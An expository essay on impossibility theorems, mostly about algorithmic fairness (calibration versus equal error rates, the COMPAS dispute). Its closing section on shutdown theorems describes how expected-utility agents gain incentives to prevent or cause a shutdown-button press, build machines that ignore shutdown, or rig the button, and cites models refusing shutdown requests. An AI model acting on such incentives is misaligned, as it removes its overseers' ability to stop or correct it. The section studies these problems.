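The theorem's restriction to yes-or-no outcomes matters. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome, which could be the fraction of a debt that somebody repays, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The lender can observe only whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half, so the best score is 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

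The average outcome is 0.70 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and the score is imperfect because it can't distinguish a person who repays 55% from one who repays 95%. So neither of the usual exceptions, equal averages and perfect prediction, applies. Yet both kinds of fairness hold exactly, because the score is calibrated in each group and people with the same outcome always have the same score, whichever group they belong to.

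The example works because the score captures everything about the outcome that is connected with group. If the lender only cared whether people repay more than half, the same score would be a perfect predictor, which is one of the known exceptions. Elzayn and Goldin's general conditions for such cases similarly require the data to be exactly as informative about a person's group as the outcome itself is. Real data will rarely meet this requirement.

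They also show that the impossibility returns if group A's share of the population rises (or falls) steadily with the outcome and the average score never rises faster than the outcome. The example breaks the second condition because the average score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint. Most ordinary predictions are closer to the average than the actual outcomes are, so this condition seems likely to hold for many of them, though it depends on how the model is built.

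In the original theorems, calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This result depends partly on treating outcomes as yes-or-no. Without that assumption, the conflict usually remains but is no longer inevitable. This makes little difference for COMPAS, because reoffending within two years is a yes-or-no outcome.

### Small violations

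Hardly anyone would call a score unfair because of a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, so the conflict would matter much less in practice if a slightly looser definition of equality removed it.

In the approximate version of the theorem from Kleinberg and colleagues, if the conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the two groups' base rates are within f(ε) of each other or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). The value of f(ε) is about 0.105 for an error of 1% and 0.32 for 5%. So at a tolerance of 5%, the theorem rules out nothing when the base rates are within about 32 percentage points of each other. A gap that large is far from "nearly equal", and most of the cases people argue about have smaller gaps.

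This proof doesn't rule out fair scores in that range, but they may not exist throughout it. The accounting identity gives a better idea of how close to fair a score can be. It implies that if a score is calibrated within both groups, the weighted average gap between people with the same outcome is at least the difference in base rates times the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the score doesn't explain. If a score explains a fifth of the variation and the base rates are 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, the average gap must be at least 9.6 percentage points. In the invented example, the base rates differ by 30 points and the score leaves 79% of the variation unexplained, so the gap must be at least 24 points, and it is actually 26.

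The conflict therefore shrinks smoothly as base rates converge or predictions improve. Requiring exact equality does not cause it. But if base rates differ by only a few points, the gap in error rates may be too small to matter.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It examines when a yes-or-no test can have nearly equal PPV, FNR and FPR across groups. The formula shows why this is possible when base rates differ moderately. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B, a test could have a PPV of 65% and miss 45% of reoffenders in group A, and have a PPV of 60% and miss 40% in group B. The false positive rates would then be 30% and 27%, so all three measures would differ by five points or less. If group B's base rate were 20% instead, the same PPVs and miss rates would still leave false positive rates of 30%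 and 10%, which are not nearly equal.

Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy the formula in both groups. Allowing gaps of up to ten points between the groups, instead of none, increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to five points allowed, there were many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and more common for tests with a higher PPV.

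They also derive a simple formula for the size of the solution space, but it uses overall accuracy in place of PPV. That is an easier problem, because accuracy, FPR and FNR can each be exactly equal across groups with different base rates if the test's FPR equals its FNR. So the formula is of limited use for understanding the conflict over COMPAS.

The more striking result is from real data. Bell and colleagues used five datasets:

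- Ukrainian school-leaving exams
- the performance of Portuguese high school students
- loan defaults in Taiwan
- diabetes risk in Bangladesh
- American census data on matters such as income and employment

They combined sixteen outcomes with characteristics like sex, race or living in a rural area, which gave 32 cases. For each case, they asked whether some percentage of the people could be selected so that PPV, FNR and FPR were nearly equal across groups, without lowering overall PPV. "Nearly equal" meant one group's rate was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the other's. They prefer ratios because a fixed margin can be too lenient for small rates. For example, false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within five points of each other, but one is twenty times the other.

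Every percentage of people selected worked in 15 of the 32 cases, some percentages worked in 14, and none worked in only 3. The size of the difference in base rates did not by itself determine which cases failed. No percentage worked for German exam results in rural and urban areas, which had base rates of 27% and 9%. For long commutes among racial groups, the largest difference was slightly bigger, at 21 points, but the base rates were closer to 50%, and selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people worked. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, and only selections of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. Small selections are easier because a well-calibrated test has a higher PPV when it selects only the riskiest people.

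Splitting people into finer groups tends to make the criteria harder to satisfy together, since the largest difference in base rates can only stay the same or grow. For income in the American data, the largest difference was 11 percentage points by sex, 20 by race, and 30 by race and sex together. Every percentage worked for sex alone, but only 5% to 50% worked for race and 5% to 35% for the combination.

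These results are weaker evidence about real prediction than they seem. Bell and colleagues gave an optimisation program the true outcomes and let it choose people directly, rather than training models to make the selections. They required that 30% of those selected be mistakes, and the program could put the mistakes in whichever group made the groups' rates come out even. They argue that if such a selection exists then so does a model that makes it, because a function could look up each person's row in the data. That is true, but nobody can use such a function on new people whose outcomes are unknown. The experiment shows that the arithmetic usually allows near-equality at a PPV of 70%. It doesn't show whether the available features allow it, and Bell and colleagues leave that open when they ask how to find these models.

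So the two findings are compatible. Small differences in base rates make small gaps unavoidable, and a tolerance of five points or 20% is often enough to cover them. But a large difference, or a score with little predictive power, leaves gaps that no reasonable tolerance would cover. Bell and colleagues are right that the theorem isn't "a rigid barrier", but how much this helps depends on the case.

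### Calibrating the score and equalizing the decision

The last way around the conflict uses the fact that a court or a bank usually has both a score and a decision based on it. Kleinberg and colleagues impose all their conditions on the score, and Chouldechova imposes all of hers on the high-risk flag. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, ask whether the score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions have equal error rates, with the same cutoff for everybody.

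They show that, with a cutoff of c, this is possible exactly when some decision rule has equal error rates and, in each group, at least a fraction c of the flagged people and less than a fraction c of the others have the outcome. These limits apply because everyone flagged has a score of at least c, and calibrated scores match the actual rates on average.

Suppose that a person's group and the original flag are all that anyone knows about the people in the invented groups. The false positive rate in A is 40%, and nobody can lower it without missing more reoffenders. The natural way to equalize the error rates is to make the test worse for B, by flagging some people there at random until its rates match those in A. As calculated above, only 27% of the flagged people in B would then reoffend, while 40% of the unflagged people in A do. Calibrated scores would therefore be lower for the flagged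 members of B than for the unflagged members of A, so no single cutoff could flag the former without also flagging the latter. Other ways of equalizing the rates fail for the same reason, except for flagging everybody or nobody.

Better data would change this. Suppose new information lowers the test's false positive rate in group A to 10%, while the test still misses 40% of A's reoffenders. Both error rates then match those in B. In A, 86% of flagged people reoffend, as do 31% of those not flagged. In B the figures are still 60% and 10%. If these four percentages are used as the scores, the scores are calibrated, and any cutoff between 31% and 60% gives equal error rates, even though the base rates are 50% and 20%. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that more informative data can only expand the set of solutions, so leaving out sensitive information can make it harder to meet these fairness criteria.

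They tested their method on two real datasets. For COMPAS, they used the Broward County scores and a cutoff of 0.54, which corresponds to ProPublica's definition of high risk. The method removed the racial differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. It is partly random, so two defendants with the same original score can get different new ones.

The other application used an American household survey to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Here the aim was only to give people who could pay the same chance of a loan whether or not they had studied beyond secondary school. A model built purely for accuracy approved 79.5% of the more educated people who could pay and 66.1% of the less educated. After the adjustment, it approved 72.7% of both groups, and the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532 on the paper's scale. Requiring calibration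 as well as equal approval rates did not increase the lender's loss further. Leaving out sensitive features was worse for everybody. Approval rates among people who could pay fell to 60.3% for the more educated and 51.8% for the less educated, and the lender's loss was 0.591.

This is a real gain, because two properties that many people had thought incompatible can both hold in COMPAS once each applies to a different output. But the average scores of people with the same outcome still differ between groups. In the invented example with better data, reoffenders have an average score of 0.64 in A and 0.40 in B, so the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem remains for anyone who uses the scores directly. The method also requires knowing the cutoff in advance, or at least a range for it, and a wider range leaves fewer solutions and less accurate scores.

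The formula still applies to the decisions, so with equal error rates and unequal base rates, the flags can't be equally reliable in the two groups, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. Northpointe had defended COMPAS partly on the ground that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, but this is no longer true under the adjusted scores.

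## Whether fairness requires both criteria

The theorems about risk scores concern numbers, so it takes a further argument to conclude that no predictor can be fair. That argument has four premises:

1. Fairness requires calibration within groups.
2. Fairness requires error-rate balance.
3. Fairness is a property of the predictor, so one and the same predictor has to meet both requirements.
4. The groups have different base rates, and prediction is imperfect.

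Many writers have accepted the conclusion. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden quotes several, including Sandra Mayson, who wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* that "Race neutrality is not attainable". The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws the milder and more common lesson that people who build predictors must choose which ethical trade-offs to make.

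The fourth premise is a fact about particular groups at a particular time, and it can change. Otto Sahlgren has suggested that collective action could gradually remove the relevant differences in base rates, at least in restricted local settings, so that both criteria could eventually be met at the same time. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, a reply from 2025, welcomes the attention to feasibility but argues that it plays only a limited role in judging algorithmic fairness. A court deciding on bail this week must still take the base rates as they are, so the other three premises matter more.

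### Coins and rooms

The best-known argument against requiring error-rate balance is a thought experiment from Hedden. Everyone in a population gets a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each coin's label gives its exact chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and forecasts heads for everyone with a score above 0.5.

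Suppose room A ends up with 12 people whose coins are labeled 0.75 and 8 whose coins are labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
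| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Forecasts of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| All forecasts that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria that people have proposed as necessary for fairness. The coin predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups, yet it seems perfectly fair. It ignores the room, it uses only the feature that matters, that feature is not a stand-in for the room, and no other predictor can be expected to do as well. If the coin predictor is fair, this one case is enough to show that fairness doesn't require any of the other ten criteria.

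The example is more telling because the base rates are equal, so the theorem allows a predictor to satisfy both criteria. For example, a predictor could ignore the labels and give everybody 0.5. But any predictor that satisfies both must discard information about the people in room A, because the labels separate people better there than in room B. It is hard to believe that fairness between rooms requires this.

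One objection is that these forecasts are trivially fair because nothing happens to anybody as a result of them. Hedden replies that if only the use of a forecast can be unfair, it is more natural to apply fairness to decisions and not to predictors. Even if payoffs were attached to the forecasts, nobody would be worse off because of their room.

A more serious worry is that rooms differ from races, because rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence which coins people hold. Hedden accepts this but gives a second version of the case. In this version, a perfectly calibrated algorithm predicts any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, from any features, including those people have because of past injustice. The people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anybody because of their room.

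This seems a convincing argument that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it depends partly on the random assignment. If each room held thousands of people, random assignment would make the two sets of labels nearly identical, and the error rates would nearly match. A large gap between two large groups must therefore have a cause other than chance, and that cause may be unfair. Hedden allows for this by accepting that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness.

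### The reply that people are not coins

The main published reply concerns where the probabilities come from. In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues point out that we can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't learn a defendant's risk by releasing them a thousand times. Tools like COMPAS instead estimate a person's risk from the records of similar people.

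They argue that this difference matters morally. Suppose one car insurer sets a driver's premium using only that driver's own record, and another uses the accident records of people of the same age and sex. The second insurer charges drivers for what other people did. Many philosophers hold that we have some duty to treat people as individuals, and predicting from other people's records seems to violate it. Stronger reasons can override this duty. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about similar patients if that makes a patient more likely to live. But predictions from other people's records need a justification, which may succeed only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equal error rates might make it proportionate.

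One fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to refute the general claim that fairness requires that criterion. But if the algorithm belongs to a rare type, the criterion could still be necessary for the fairness of the common type. Viganò and colleagues think that Hedden's counterexample is of the rare type, since most algorithms make predictions about a person from other people's data.

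Viganò and colleagues are right that the coin example alone leaves this possibility open. However, Hedden's second version seems to rule it out, because it covers algorithms that predict loan defaults from other borrowers' records. If predicting from such records is wrong, it wrongs everyone the algorithm scores, in both rooms, and it is unclear why equal error rates between the rooms would make up for that. Viganò and colleagues say only that a criterion such as equal error rates could turn out to be necessary, and their argument supports no more than that.

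### How risk is spread within a group

The coin example works because the people in room A are mostly clear cases, while everybody in room B is close to the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that real groups differ in the same way, so their error rates differ even when a court holds everybody to the same standard.

An invented example shows this without relying on chance or unequal base rates. A court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 30%. Groups C and D have 200 people each.

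| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 100 people at 40%, 100 at 10% | 50 people at 70%, 150 at 10% |
| Base rate | 25% | 25% |
| Detained | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 60/150 = 40% | 15/150 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 15/50 = 30% |

A person in group C who would not reoffend is four times as likely to go to jail as such a person in group D. But the court treats people with the same risk the same way. The rates differ because the people it detains in C have a risk only a little above the threshold, so most of them would not have reoffended.

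The court could equalize the error rates by also detaining 50 people in group D with a 10% risk, chosen at random. Of these, 45 would not have reoffended, so D's false positive rate would rise to 40%, and its false negative rate would fall to 20%. The flags would also be equally reliable, since 40% of the people detained in each group would reoffend. All three measures in Chouldechova's theorem would then be equal, but the court would be jailing 50 people in group D while releasing everybody in group C with the same risk. This seems far more unfair than the original gap in error rates.

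Whether a court applies one standard depends on how it treats people just above and just below the threshold. Error rates are averages over everyone on each side of the threshold, so they don't reliably show whether the standard is the same. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the data from Broward County. The police rearrested 21% of the black defendants for violent offences and 12% of the white defendants. Their model predicted these arrests about equally well for both races: the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. With one threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was still much higher for black defendants. The least costly way to equalize it would be a threshold of 31% for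 black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its own conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.)

Making a predictor worse can also remove the gap in false positive rates. Blurring the scores of black defendants, by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score, equalised the rates only once predictive performance had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Even a harmful policy can lower a group's false positive rate. Suppose a court detains 30 of a group's 100 non-reoffenders. If police then arrest another 100 members of the group for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all and none reoffends, the rate falls from 30% to 15%.

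This argument, however, depends on accurate estimates of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel believe that the arrest figures reflect real differences, which are partly a product of past discrimination. If biased policing inflates one group's recorded risk, a common threshold for recorded risk is a stricter standard for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel also assume that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, though they concede that different thresholds could be right if detention does more harm in one community than in another. These are good reasons to distrust a common threshold in some places, but equal error rates would not fix either problem. Those rates would be calculated from the same police records and would take no account of how much harm each error does.

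### Belief and action

The intuitive case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. COMPAS is not calibrated by sex. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5, so a judge who relied on the scores would jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

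They also show that calibration is far from enough for fairness. A bank that wants to refuse black applicants can score everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white people in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank will turn down reliable borrowers in poor areas. But the impossibility argument only needs calibration to be necessary for fairness.

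In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) denies that fairness requires calibration. She argues that calibration and its relatives concern what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues.

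Hellman then asks whether unequal accuracy is unfair. A professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether this is unfair to men seems to depend on the errors, which might mostly give men better marks than they deserve. A well-prepared man can still complain that the exam fails to distinguish him from weaker men. But if nobody looking at the marks knows who is a man, a well-prepared woman can make the same complaint, because employers can't distinguish her from those weaker men either. So the complaint is about the quality of the exam, not about how men are treated compared with women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints, and leaves open whether non-comparative complaints concern fairness.

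The exam example supports the claim that extra noise for one group need not be unfair to it. The example is less convincing when the errors are systematic. The COMPAS scores overstate women's risk, and a judge who acts on them will treat women worse than equally risky men. Hellman can reply that the direction of the errors makes this unfair and that the lack of calibration is only evidence of it. But then calibration still matters for action whenever people act on scores without correcting them.

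Hellman does not think that error rates settle the question either. In her invented disease test, a positive result is right about 75% of the time for both groups, the Greens and the Blues. The test gives a false positive to 59% of healthy Greens and a false negative to 9% of sick Greens. For Blues, the figures are 8% and 58%. It looks as if someone had decided that false positives matter much less for Greens than for Blues. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio between the two kinds of error as a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, but not as unfairness itself. This caution is needed because groups C and D also have different ratios (2 to 1 and 1 to 3), although the court applies one standard to both.

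### Films and parole

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on what people use the score for. They start from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of wrongful discrimination. Roughly, it requires that somebody treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group, and that such acts leave members of that group worse off than others.

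Their first case is a film recommender whose scores should give the probability that a user will like each film. A good film is worth +1 to the viewer, a bad one −1, and not watching 0, so it makes sense to watch whenever the score is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for Ann and other women, but not for Bob and other men. If all probabilities are equally common, Ann gains 0.25 per recommendation on average, and no rule could do better. Bob skips some films he would probably like and watches some he would probably hate, so men are worse off because of how the system treats them.

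Equal error rates would not solve this. Suppose the system wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but men have a 10% chance of liking those films and women a 40% chance. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In the second case, a judge uses high-risk and low-risk flags to decide on parole. The only harm to defendants that counts is staying in prison when they would not have reoffended. The flags come from calibrated scores, and the judge has chosen different cutoffs for men and women to make the error rates equal. A flag therefore means something different for each sex. But men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same harm on average, so Loi and Heitz conclude that there is no discrimination.

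The film case is a good reason to want calibration when people use scores to make choices for themselves. The parole case doesn't show that miscalibrated scores can be fair, because the scores behind the flags are still calibrated. Its conclusion also depends on averaging the harm over non-reoffenders only, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. If 50% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 40% of the non-reoffenders of each sex in prison, then 20% of all the men and 32% of all the women suffer the harm.

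Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects calibration as a requirement more generally. The argument is that we do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. This has some force, but employers rarely have the figures that would reveal miscalibration in their own judgments, so the absence of complaints may only reflect missing data.

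### The predictor or the decision

If calibration matters for beliefs and error rates matter for actions, the two criteria apply to different things, so the third premise is false and the contradiction disappears. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) makes the related criticism that much of the literature reduces evaluating a policy to evaluating a model that predicts one outcome. Hinsch (2026) discusses the two criteria together with the older distinction between procedural and distributive justice, which also suggests that they could apply to different questions.

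Hedden concludes that a society could leave a fair predictor alone and deal with unjust effects elsewhere, through criminal justice reform, reparations or different thresholds for different groups. He compares this to charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but may burden poorer people. He thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut poorer people's income tax than to exempt them. Hedden admits that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that it can then be right to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it.

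Separating the score from the decision has a drawback, though. As the previous section explained, calibrated scores and equal error rates can coexist under a single cutoff only if the data are good enough. Otherwise, the court has to use different cutoffs or a lottery, like the one that put 50 low-risk people from group D in jail. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that enforcing a fairness metric this way often fails to produce the fair outcomes that motivated it, and can even harm the people it should protect.

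### Different criteria for different causes

A different approach asks why the groups differ in the data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, the idea that a prediction about somebody should have been the same if that person had belonged to a different race or sex. Nobody can observe this directly. But they prove that it is equivalent to a different statistical criterion in each of three situations:

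- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only features that race does not affect. These are equally common in both groups, so it flags the same share of each, which is called demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** Wealth and illness both affect who has a lab test and so gets into the data. Here counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal error rates.
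- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and race and financial history both affect who becomes one. People with the same history repay equally often whatever their race, so here counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration.

An invented version of the second case shows how a predictor can meet one criterion but not the other. Suppose an illness is equally common among rich and poor people, and a blood marker is present in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Rich people often get tested when they are healthy, so the lab's records cover 100 ill and 400 healthy rich people but 100 ill and 100 healthy poor people. A predictor that flags everyone with the marker has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. But 80% of the flagged poor people are ill, compared with 50% of the flagged rich people. This gap comes from a difference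 in base rates that exists only in the lab's records, not from a fault in the predictor.

Anthis and Veitch checked their results on US census income data. They added an artificial group attribute, introduced one kind of bias at a time, and measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from meeting each criterion.

| Bias | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
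|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the predictor meets the criterion specified in the theorem and fails the other two. This is expected because the simulated biases were built to match the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about real data.

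*The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, a 2026 blog post by Hoze, concludes that fairness does not typically require all three criteria at once. If only one kind of bias is at work, only one criterion is a sign of fairness, and failing the others is no objection to a predictor. In crime prediction, if biased recording is the only problem, the right test is neither calibration nor equal error rates, so the result supports neither side of the COMPAS dispute.

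Real data may contain several biases at once, however, and Anthis and Veitch do not claim that some criterion always matches counterfactual fairness. They also assume that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that group membership does not affect the outcome. This assumption is false if poverty and past discrimination make some people more likely to reoffend. It is also often unclear what the counterfactual means. Anthis and Veitch imagine a black defendant called Bob and ask whether a white Bob would have had the same school, job and neighbourhood, but they leave the question open.

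### If the criteria are only symptoms

In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher proposes treating all the statistical criteria as evidence. Meeting a criterion can be a sign of fairness and violating it a sign of unfairness, but no criterion is necessary or sufficient. If either calibration or error-rate balance is only evidence, the argument that fairness is impossible fails, because it needs both to be requirements. A predictor that meets only the other criterion can still be fair.

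When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, every predictor, whether or not it is fair, will show at least one of the two symptoms. An auditor therefore learns very little from the presence of a gap, and its size and cause matter more. A common threshold produces a false positive rate of 40% in group C, but a rate of 60% would suggest that the court was stricter with that group. To make this comparison, the auditor needs trustworthy estimates of individual risk, which are hardest to get where police records may be biased.

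Another conflict doesn't depend on calibration. Somebody might think a court should treat people with equal risks equally and also make no more mistakes about one group than another. In groups C and D, the only policies that do both give everybody the same chance of detention, whatever their risk. The two groups have equal base rates, so the conflict comes from how risk is distributed within them and from what people want of the decision. Equal false positive rates alone are easier to achieve. The court could detain everybody with a 70% risk and a random quarter of those with a 40% risk, which would lower the rate to 10% in both groups, but it would then release 30 more people who go on to reoffend.

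## The shutdown theorems

People disagree much less about what operators should want from an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, than about what fairness requires of a risk score. The agent should do its job well and stop when its operators tell it to. The shutdown theorems concern whether one agent can do both.

Today's agents mostly shut down when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models mid-task with requests to shut down, and the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The theorems are about more capable agents, which know that people can switch them off and could act to prevent it. Such an agent will often have a reason to interfere, because it can reach most goals more easily while it is running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch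 coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

### A button and five criteria

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the problem that later work builds on. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though resisting would serve its current goals better. Such a system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs its safety mechanisms, or at least reports when they break, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

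They then studied the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and listed five criteria for an agent that has one:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

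The agent in the model maximizes expected utility. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design scores the outcome by the agent's normal goal if nobody presses the button, and gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

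The shutdown reward is hard to choose. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either reduces the value of running to 9. If the shutdown reward is below 7.75, the agent does best by making the press less likely. If the reward is above 10.25, it does best by making the press more likely. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between these values. If interfering reduces the value of running by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that a low enough reward makes it worthwhile for the agent to prevent shutdown, and a high enough one makes it worthwhile to cause it.

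Holtman (2019) simulated a similar case in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. People will eventually turn against petrol cars and press a button, after which petrol cars earn −2. The agent can divert some production into lobbying people to press the button earlier or later. When electric cars earned 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for delay, and when they earned 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier press. Among the values Holtman tried, the agent did no lobbying only at 2.

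### Making the agent indifferent

Even a perfectly chosen reward for shutting down would not stay right for long. If the agent won the lottery, for example, it would suddenly have much more to lose from shutdown. The reward therefore has to adjust itself, an idea that goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI that turns against people. This offers little protection if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

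In the version Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent gets a correction on top of its normal shutdown reward. The correction equals the utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus what it would expect from the shutdown reward alone. The agent therefore always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

This design does much of what one would want. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on its final action and so can't change which final action is best. It also won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. But before it learns about the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press it, and this leads to two failures.

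One concerns the machines that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Software that halts safely on command takes a little more work, so running is worth 99 with it and 100 without it. If somebody presses the button, the safe software gives a shutdown reward of 0, and the other gives −1,000 because the machines carry on. The correction is 99 for the safe software and 1,100 for the other, so the totals after a press are 99 and 100, and the agent chooses the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will do so however small the saving and however bad the result of a shutdown, which violates the fourth criterion.

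The other failure is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed whenever its luck is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, which violates the third criterion. In a more complicated world, an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people press the button.

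Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the correction might solve the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the software, because the fourth and fifth criteria are in tension. An agent has to use resources to keep its creations shutdownable, which leaves fewer for its normal goal, and it is unclear how much it should use. They concluded that the problem was wide open, and suspected that no simple combination of a normal goal and a shutdown goal would work.

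The 2015 theorems rule out particular designs, but they don't show that the five criteria are incompatible. Holtman later constructed an agent that provably meets all five in a mathematical model, provided that nothing in its world is strong enough to break the safety mechanism. Holtman also found a case in which an agent meets all five and is still less corrigible than people would like.

### Preferences over possible lives

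Thornley wanted results that cover many agent designs, and so assumed only that an agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, without assuming a utility function. These preferences are over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions (roughly, the agent's possible lives), and over lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so a lottery represents what the agent expects from an action.

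In this setting, an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first when offered both. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference, and the distinction matters for the theorems. Someone choosing between two envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either envelope settles the choice. Someone may also have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, but a slightly higher salary for the accountant may not settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

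An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Any agent that maximizes expected utility has complete preferences, because of any two expected utilities, either one is larger or they are equal.

### The First Theorem: preferences lead to interference

The First Theorem is about situations in which the agent can affect only the probability that somebody presses its button. Its three options are to Leave the button alone, try to Prevent a press, or try to Cause one. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if it chooses Leave, 0.1 if Prevent and 0.9 if Cause.

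If running is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0, Prevent has an expected utility of 9, Leave has 5 and Cause has 1. An expected-utility maximizer therefore chooses Prevent. If the two values were swapped, it would choose Cause.

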